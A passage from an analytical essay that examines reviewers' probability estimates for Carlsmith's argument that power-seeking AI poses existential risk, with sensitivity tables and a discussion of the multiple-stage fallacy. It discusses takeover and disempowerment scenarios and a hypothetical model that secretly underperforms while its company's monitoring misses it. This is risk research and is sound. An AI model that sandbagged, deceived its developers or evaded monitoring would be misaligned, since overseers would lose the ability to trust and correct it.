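Lifland pointed out that people might deploy unsafe systems that aren't even superficially attractive. The alignment difficulty premise excludes these cases, so neither his 75% for that premise nor his 90% for high-impact failures covers them. This is one reason the risk could be higher than the product of the six credences. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%, compared with 30% for the six premises together, but the difference also includes other kinds of AI catastrophe.

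The anonymous software engineer objected to the comparison with climate change because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. The engineer gave 80% for alignment difficulty but only 10% for high-impact failures. If developers are few and careful, that would help explain the 10%, but the engineer also expected early warnings to prevent the worst failures.

The objection is good on who can build APS systems but weaker on who can deploy them, because a single developer can sell access to thousands of customers, each of whom decides how much to let the system do. Carlsmith similarly says that deployment is often a series of decisions to give a system a little more influence, rather than a single launch.

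Soares was the most pessimistic about people's competence. He expected the final stage of AI development to be more like the Second World War of *Catch-22*, in which everyone is bumbling, than that of *Saving Private Ryan*, in which people do their duty with a clear purpose. He thought developers would feel cornered and persuade themselves that their systems looked safe despite the evidence. On this view, things go wrong if alignment takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment, even if alignment is not extraordinarily hard.

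The public spreadsheet has no separate figures from Soares for the six premises, but he estimated them in his comments, rounding to the nearest 5%. He gave 100% for incentives, 90% for alignment difficulty and 95% for high-impact failures, and suspected that his figures were still too low.

Carlsmith was less pessimistic. He expected long delays between building an advanced system and using it widely, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology. For example, he didn't think the army would put its first advanced AI system in charge of nuclear weapons. If the head of a laboratory saw a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, he expected a much stronger reaction than retraining the system until it stopped writing them. He was less sure how people would react to subtler signs of danger. He also noted that some kinds of incompetence, such as overreacting to small accidents,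 could make people safer.

Four other reviewers bear on deployment less directly:

- Levinstein (65% for alignment difficulty and 80% for high-impact failures) wanted more attention to the possibility that people will voluntarily give AI systems power.
- Kokotajlo (75% and 90%) doubted that civilisation would respond adequately to the danger.
- Tarsney (50% and 40%) was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures.
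- Wallace (30% and 95%) tied the ability to build APS systems to an understanding of their goals, which would leave fewer doubtful systems to release.

### What would count as evidence

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how people respond to warnings. Soares called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that the world still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research. He thought only a handful of academics wanted that research and that its benefits were doubtful, so he saw no reason to expect more restraint over AI, which huge business interests want to keep developing. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought people's reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans, and nations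 threatening to bomb any country that built a large enough computing cluster.

These precedents are only loosely similar to the decision to release a new system. In each, people chose how to respond after the harm had occurred, whereas a developer who doubts a system has to choose before anything has gone wrong. Two hypothetical cases are closer to that decision.

Suppose a company with strong competitors finds signs of deception in a nearly finished model, cancels the launch and sells a better model a few months later. This would support Aschenbrenner's expectation of caution and count against the strongest version of Soares's view, that people in that position talk themselves into going ahead. It would also fit Carlsmith's view, since he did not expect developers to release systems that failed their tests badly enough.

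But a delay of a few months may do a company little harm. If so, the case shows what a company does when it loses little by holding back, not what it would do if a rival were about to take its customers for good. One careful decision by one developer also doesn't show what the least careful developer will do. And the tests found the problem in this case, whereas Carlsmith's main worry is about systems that pass their tests.

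Suppose staff discover that a model customers are already using has been doing poor work on certain tasks while appearing to try, and that the company's monitoring software missed this. Carlsmith's concern about deception would look stronger, because developers decide whether to release a system based on what they believe about it, and the tools meant to inform them would have failed.

Carlsmith thought that some AI systems might help people detect deception in others. If a model did that job badly without anyone noticing, developers who relied on it would know less about the next model when they decided whether to release it.

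Garfinkel could fairly answer that doing poor work is very different from trying to conquer the world, and that staff did eventually notice. We would also learn little about recklessness from the case, because a developer can't ignore a warning it hasn't yet received. A harder test would be a serious warning about a system that its developer could not withhold without losing its lead.

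## How much the overall risk estimate depends on these steps

In a product of credences, halving any one of them halves the total. Carlsmith's six credences multiply to 5.14%. With the other five fixed, the total is proportional to the credence in the incentives premise:

total = 6.42% × credence in strong incentives.

A reader who accepts all of Carlsmith's other figures but puts the probability of strong incentives at 50% gets a total risk of 3.2%. The total is 1.3% with Thorstad's 20% and 5.8% with the 90% that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose. At 100%, it is 6.4%, so an argument about incentives can't raise the total above that unless it also changes one of the other figures.

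The table repeats the exercise for every premise, moving one credence at a time to the lowest and highest figures that reviewers gave.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Total across that range | Total if the premise is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 10% to 99% | 0.8% to 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01% to 10.3% | 12.8% |
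| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 0.8% to 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06% to 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% | 5.4% |

The ranges leave out the anonymous computer scientist's answers on the last two premises, which were far below 1% and far below 0.1%. Carlsmith suspected that this reviewer had misread the final premise.

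The incentives premise can change the overall estimate by a smaller factor than any other premise except the final one. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment can raise or lower it by much more, because Carlsmith's credence of 40% in each is well below 100% and some reviewers' credences were close to zero.

When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end estimates for all six premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The six credences have to average about 46% to reach 1% and about 86% to reach 40%, so these extremes come from moving all of them together. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Ten of the eleven reviewers gave the incentives premise a credence between 50% and 90%. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, those figures give totals of 3.2% to 5.8%, a narrower range than the variation in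 his own central estimate.

By the same arithmetic, a change of mind about incentives can't alone explain Carlsmith's May 2022 revision to over 10%, since even certainty about them would give only 6.4%. The product of his other credences must have risen by more than half, or he must have come to see more risk outside the six premises.

The effect of deployment is harder to isolate because Carlsmith gave it no separate credence. His 65% on high-impact failures implies at least 65% on the deployment of unsafe systems, given the earlier premises. If he were certain of deployment, his total would therefore rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, to 7.9%. If he were also certain of strong incentives, it would be at most just under 10%.

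Doubts about deployment can lower the overall estimate much more. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will deploy such systems can't give high-impact failures more than 10%, so their overall estimate is at most 0.8% if they keep Carlsmith's other figures. Aschenbrenner gave examples of an over-cautious society but kept Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures. His total would have been much lower if he had let those examples change that figure.

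### Giving every reviewer the same figure for incentives

Another way to measure the premise's importance is to remove the disagreement about it. Four reviewers already agreed with Carlsmith's 80%. For the other seven, the table shows how the product of each reviewer's credences changes if their credence in this premise is also set to 80%.

| Reviewer | Own figure for incentives | Total with own figure | Total with 80% |
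|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.00002% | 0.00009% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | under 0.001% | under 0.002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Nanda | 50% | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| Lifland | 90% | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 43.5% | 38.7% |

Nanda's estimate rises the most in percentage points, to just above Levinstein's. The change matters for whether Nanda's risk estimate is nearer to 10% or 15%, but it hardly narrows the gap between the optimists and pessimists. Garfinkel's estimate stays at 0.4% and Aschenbrenner's at 0.5%, while Kokotajlo's is still near 40%.

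This comparison leaves out Thorstad and the computer scientist, whose estimates are so far below everyone else's that they hide the pattern among the rest. It also leaves out Soares, who gave no separate figures on the form. Among the remaining nine reviewers, Kokotajlo's total is 108 times Garfinkel's, the lowest. The next table shows how far that ratio falls when Carlsmith's figure for one premise replaces each reviewer's own.

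| Premise on which all nine agree with Carlsmith | Highest total ÷ lowest total |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| APS systems feasible | 42 |
| Incentives | 96 |
| Alignment difficulty | 45 |
| High-impact failures | 60 |
| Disempowerment | 34 |
| Existential catastrophe | 82 |

If the two ends of the group agreed about incentives, the gap between their overall risk estimates would shrink less than if they agreed about any other premise. They differ more even on the final premise, which Carlsmith had thought about least.

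Thorstad gave the lowest figure for incentives and the lowest overall risk estimate. Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 233,000 times his. That factor is the product of the ratios between their figures for each step, so the logarithms of those ratios add up to log₁₀ 233,000 ≈ 5.37. Carlsmith's figure for incentives is four times Thorstad's, and log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.60, so incentives account for 0.60 ÷ 5.37, or about 11% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Alignment difficulty accounts for 48% and disempowerment for 35%.

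In the same calculation for Kokotajlo, whose product is about 8.5 times Carlsmith's, incentives account for 6% of the gap, alignment difficulty for 29% and disempowerment for 40%. Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's views on whether people will want to build APS systems account for little of their disagreement about AI risk.

The superforecasters' estimates show that a high probability of strong incentives does not imply a high overall risk. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their first three combined with his last three would give an overall risk of about 10%, and the reverse combination would give 0.1%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that their medians imply a probability of about 10% that misaligned AI systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage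 by 2070, close to the 13.5% implied by Carlsmith's credences. The large disagreement is over whether that damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

### Risk in worlds without strong incentives

A low credence in incentives reduces the total. But the total is only a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out worlds in which AI causes a catastrophe even though few people had a strong reason to build it. The lower a reviewer's credence in incentives, the more of these worlds the total leaves out.

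There is a simple limit on how much this can matter. Let *F* be the credence that APS systems will be feasible and *s* the credence in strong incentives. Let *r* be the probability, in worlds with strong incentives, that the remaining four premises are true, and let *q* be the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe in worlds where APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak. The six-premise product is

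*F* × *s* × *r*.

Adding the worlds with weak incentives gives

*F* × (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*).

If those worlds are no more dangerous than the others, so that *q* is at most *r*, the second expression can't exceed *F* × *r*. That is the original product divided by *s*. The omission can therefore make the total too low by at most a factor of 1 ÷ *s*:

| Credence in strong incentives | Largest possible understatement |
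|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 65% | 1.54 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |

Carlsmith's estimate could rise to at most 6.4%, the figure he would reach if he were certain of strong incentives. Nanda's could rise from 9% to 18%, and the software engineer's from 2.3% to 4.5%. Thorstad's would be only about 0.0001% even after a fivefold increase. The estimates also omit catastrophes in which some later premise is false, such as those Lifland had in mind where people deploy systems that don't look attractive, and these limits don't account for them.

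Most people should end up well below the ceiling. Carlsmith's two sets of figures imply that alignment difficulty has only a 15% chance of holding without strong incentives. If his credences for the last three premises stayed the same in those worlds, they would add

0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.247 ≈ 0.5%,

which takes the total from 5.1% to 5.6%. This fits with the percentage point or two that he was willing to add for every scenario outside the six premises. He also said he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

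How close a reviewer should come to the ceiling depends on why their figure for incentives is low. One reviewer might give 50% because they expect narrow tools to do most of the world's work. The scenarios they leave out contain few planners of any sort, so the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe in them is small. Another might give 50% because they read "strategic awareness" very strictly. The scenarios they leave out may include many capable planners that just miss the definition, and Carlsmith lists power-seeking by systems that don't qualify as APS among the cases his premises exclude. The second reviewer should come close to doubling the total.

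Soares had in mind a broader class of dangerous systems than Carlsmith did and gave strategic awareness little importance, so a strict reading of that term would exclude many scenarios he considered dangerous.

The limit fails if worlds with weak incentives are more dangerous than worlds with strong ones. That could happen if nobody prepared for planning systems because nobody expected to sell them, and then an enthusiast built one. If worlds with weak incentives were twice as dangerous, a reviewer who gave strong incentives a 50% chance would have understated the total risk by a factor of three instead of two. This scenario is strange, since weak demand should mean fewer systems, smaller budgets and less temptation to deploy anything that looks doubtful.

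### When one belief affects several steps

Changing one credence at a time assumes that the reason for changing it doesn't affect the others, which is often false for the incentives premise. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith wrote that planning and strategic awareness may give AI systems no competitive advantage in fields that matter for power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. If so, he said, this would affect both the incentives premise and the premises about correction, which concern whether society can contain a misaligned system after something has gone wrong. People would have less reason to build APS systems, and anyone who had to fight one could use ordinary tools that were just as good.

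An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that planning gives a large advantage.

| | Planning gives an advantage (80%) | It gives none (20%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Disempowerment, given the earlier premises | 42% | 2% | 40% |

I chose these figures so that the combined ones match Carlsmith's. The 80% for incentives is a weighted average, 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 20%. The 40% for disempowerment is conditional on strong incentives, which are evidence that planning is useful and raise the probability of that from 80% to 0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 95%. The weighted average is then 0.95 × 42% + 0.05 × 2% = 40%.

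Someone who forgot to make this adjustment would use the original 80% and get 34% for disempowerment, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 4.4%. Critics of multi-step estimates worry most about this mistake.

The correlation matters much more to someone who finds out whether planning is useful. If planning gives no advantage, the incentives step falls to 20%, the disempowerment step to 2%, and the total to 0.06%. Lowering only the incentives step to 20% gave a total of 1.3%, about twenty times as high. If planning does give an advantage, the total rises only to 6.4%. So in the example, good evidence that planners are no better than other systems would be very reassuring, while evidence that they are better would add little to the worry.

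The reviewers' answers don't show whether they reasoned like this. Those who put the probability of strong incentives below 80% put the probability of disempowerment anywhere from under 1% to 90%. This range is compatible with the argument, because their disempowerment estimates assume strong incentives and so exclude most scenarios in which planning turns out to be useless.

### The multiple-stage objection

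Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the three errors Yudkowsky had in mind. People don't update their beliefs enough after assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Carlsmith warned of much the same three errors in his report, and said that the second applies to it because his total is a lower bound.

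The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump about even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. Soares traced the mistake to a hidden factor that linked the stages. Suppose there had been a 20% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate who would pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and otherwise his chance at each was 40%. His chance at the opening stage would have been

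0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 50%,

as Silver assumed. But his chance of passing all six would have been

0.20 × 0.90⁶ + 0.80 × 0.40⁶ ≈ 11%,

compared with 1.6% for six independent coin tosses. By the later stages he was probably the strong candidate, and his odds should have risen accordingly.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's total reflected the argument's structure more than the evidence. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. For his own estimate, Soares used the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix and got 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%. When he went quickly through the six original premises, he got about 69%, even though he was thinking about this bias. He believed both numbers were too low.

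Carlsmith replied that some events really do require many things to happen, and that fear of a fallacy shouldn't stop anyone from multiplying the steps. For example, the claim that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a tiny probability. The skill is in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. If Trump's strength as a campaigner connects the stages, it should be its own premise. For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the connecting factors might include very rapid growth in capabilities and general civilisational incompetence. He found it harder to see what would connect the technical difficulty of alignment with when APS systems arrive.

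Carlsmith conceded one specific correlation, between high-impact failures and disempowerment. He had been considering a higher credence for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI may be one that will lose control altogether. Raising that credence from 40% to 60% would take his total from 5.1% to 7.7%, a larger increase than any revision to the incentives credence could produce.

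His report also notes that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger whose five-stage estimate of 2.6% Harms criticises, similarly argues that people commit the conjunction fallacy by forgetting to multiply probabilities when they should. The blogger adds that the estimate for each stage explicitly assumed the earlier ones. Harms answers that telling yourself you are assuming the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it properly. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the next century, simply because 99% feels reasonable, and so ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

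Harms's example also shows that dividing an outcome into stages lowers its estimated probability, so dividing survival into stages raises the estimated risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith tried to counter such framing effects in an appendix by restating the argument positively, so that a reader estimates the chance that each premise is false. This gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Soares objected that the restatement still lets humanity survive if any one premise fails, so it keeps the structure he had criticized. He thought a real test would list several things that must all go right. In his example, a cautious person gives three such conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without meeting all three. They were then disagreeing about whether disaster or safety needs more explaining, and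 no rule about the number of steps can settle that.

### Comparing products with direct estimates

If multiplication biases people downwards, their direct estimates should tend to be higher than their products. Two reviewers fit this pattern. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while his product was 44%. He set the overall estimate higher partly to allow for this fallacy and partly to give some weight to people even more pessimistic than he was. Garfinkel's guess of a couple of per cent was also well above his product of 0.4%. He thought the many steps might have created some downward bias even if the argument needs them all, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

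Garfinkel's direct guess is not obviously better, though. In his review, he said he found it hard to put any probability on the report's central hypothesis, because he couldn't picture how misaligned systems would exert their power or how the world would get there. Breaking the question into steps was supposed to help with this difficulty. Still, the gap between 0.4% and 2% suggests that his total is uncertain by at least a factor of five, which is more than any change to his 80% on incentives could account for.

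Good Judgment tried to measure the effect by asking the superforecasters its extra question. In the first round, thirteen of the 21 gave overall figures that almost exactly matched the product of their six credences. One gave 5%, above a product of 2.8%, and another gave 12%, below a product of 16%. Two others gave totals far above their products, 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%.

Those two forecasters may have misunderstood the questions, so their apparent support for the objection is weak evidence. The one who stated 5% overall gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, which would make much more sense as unconditional probabilities than as probabilities conditional on the earlier premises. The thirteen matching totals are weak evidence too, since forecasters may have calculated them from their six credences instead of estimating them separately.

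In answering the supplementary questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave for the six-premise scenario. Part of the difference must come from the extra 130 years in which a catastrophe could occur, and the two sets of questions define the technology differently, so any bias could only be modest.

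The incentives premise can contribute only a little to any such bias in Carlsmith's estimate, because deleting it and keeping everything else the same would raise his total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The effect would be larger for reviewers who gave the premise 50%. One commenter on the published reviews suggested being more wary of very low probabilities in a chain than of very high ones, because giving a step 100% is no more extreme than leaving it out. By that standard, someone who gives incentives 50% needs a specific reason to think that buyers will do without APS systems, not just a general wish to sound modest.

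Carlsmith's appendix includes a three-premise version of the argument without the incentives premise, which allows a direct test of how much the estimate depends on that premise. His credences for the three premises, 65%, 35% and 20%, multiply to 4.6%. Removing a requirement can't make an event less likely, so this total should have been at least 5.1%, his six-premise estimate. The 20% for catastrophe is too low to be consistent with his six-premise figures. On those figures, worlds with strong incentives make up 32 of the 35 percentage points for alignment difficulty, and the chance of catastrophe in them is 24.7%. The 20% should therefore be at least 32/35 × 24.7% ≈ 22.6%.

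The error is small, and Carlsmith rounded both totals to 5%. If the extra steps had been lowering his estimate, the shorter argument should have given a noticeably higher total, but it gave a slightly lower one. However, he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he may have chosen the three new figures to match an answer he already had.
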